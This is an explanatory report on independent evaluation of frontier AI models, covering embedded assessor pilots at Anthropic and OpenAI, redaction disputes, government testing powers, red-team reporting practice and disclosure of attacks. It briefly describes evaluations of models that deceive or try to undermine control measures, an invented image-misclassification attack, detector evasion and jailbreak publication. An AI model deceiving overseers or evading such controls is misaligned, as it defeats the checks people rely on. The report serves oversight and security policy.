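In late 2026, the largest developers' most prominent steps gave a few chosen evaluators more access but did not protect uninvited ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic reasons that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it prefers to show the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

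The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools resembles that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance. It also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, so METR's freedom to publish depends partly on how narrowly Anthropic interprets them.

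Redactions removed important evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, not a red-team exercise. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information here, which appears broader than the preset categories. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

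A UK House of Commons committee then asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because competitors could benefit from the information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would meet the objection about competitors if nobody leaked it.

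OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

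OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions:

- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

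Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Evaluators can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, but it belongs to the organisation they are assessing.

Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six works at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them during training, testing or use inside the company. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps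 too much to produce a definite finding.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Many AI safety researchers consider the programme much more restrictive than he promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The criticism of the access seems fair, since Transluce itself rejects the comparison with an employee.

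Embedded evaluators cannot replace outside red teams. An evaluator with access to a model's reasoning may detect deception that no customer could see. But a tester with an ordinary account encounters the same filters, limits and error messages as an attacker, and may find a flaw in the surrounding software that someone studying the model would miss.

### Tests by governments

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many kinds of task, without the provider's invitation. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when the information the Commission has obtained from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

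The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may see only part of the evidence. The Act gives uninvited researchers no similar right.

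Britain relies on cooperation with developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On 3 December, Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because Elmore did not claim that the institute tests every such model.

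### What a useful report contains

Readers need enough information to judge the result and, where it is safe, repeat the test. The table shows what a report on an image service could contain, using an invented exercise in which a tester tries to make the service label photographs of cats as "teapot".

| Item | Invented entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Public labelling API, version 3.2, tested on 2–9 March with its usual filters | The provider may later change the model or the filters |
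| Access | Paid account, with permission; top five labels and their scores | Label-only attacks usually need more queries |
| Permitted change | ε = 0.05 | A larger change makes success easier |
| Query budget | At most 5,000 per image | It shows what the attack costs |
| Attempts | 100 random photographs that the service labels correctly, one run each | A few chosen examples give no success rate |
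| Success test | "Teapot" becomes the top label | Any wrong label would be an easier goal |
| Result | 62 successes and 38 failures | Failures are part of the rate |
| Fix | The provider adds a smoothing filter on 20 March | Customers can check whether they have it |
| Retest | 5 of the 62 successful images still work; a new attack succeeds on 58 of 100 photographs | An old attack can fail while a new one works |

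The retest should report how many of the old images still work and how often the attack succeeds when the tester runs the loop again with the filter in place. Here, 57 of the 62 old images no longer work, but the new success rate is 58%, and the drop from 62% could easily be due to chance. Reporting only the first result would suggest that the filter had almost solved the problem. The provider should also check how the filter affects ordinary photographs.

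A report on a chatbot or agent should also give the number of attempts per scenario and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It should identify the judge and the pass mark, and describe the software around the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told a conference in October that testing only the model can miss the effect of that software. She added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

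Reports by invited assessors should state who chose the staff, who paid, what access the assessors requested and what the company refused. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

METR's reports give examples of how to describe secret evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material behind the review, including five passages omitted from the public version of Anthropic's report, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that rely on this material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a short statement at the start that, except where noted,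 the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a deletion is minor or removes the main evidence.

### Whether to publish the attack

Testers have the strongest reason to withhold an attack when anyone can copy it and the provider has not yet fixed the flaw. A working jailbreak can be useful to someone who could never have found it. Even after one company fixes the flaw, others may remain exposed because some attacks work on several companies' models, and people may keep using unpatched copies of a downloadable model.

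Publishing lets other people check the work and improve the defences. After Blacklight's designers published their detector, another team found a way past it. If the design had stayed secret, companies might have trusted the detector for longer. Secrecy can also fail when several people find the same flaw, as happened with the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for openness. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so Cotra doubts that the field can develop safety standards from evaluators' private judgments. This is a good reason to publish test designs, results and the reasoning behind them, but a weaker reason to publish a working jailbreak, which most readers don't need to judge the testers' methods.

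Coordinated disclosure deals with much of the conflict. The tester gives the provider the full attack, allows time for a fix and then publishes. After such a disclosure, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper on extracting a model's last layer appeared. A deadline, often 90 days in software security, prevents the provider from delaying the report indefinitely. If the flaw is still open at the deadline, the tester can describe it in general terms and let another qualified team check the working attack in private.

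The tester can usually publish the target version, query count, number of attempts and success rate while keeping the attack secret. These details help customers judge how serious the flaw is but are of little use to an attacker.
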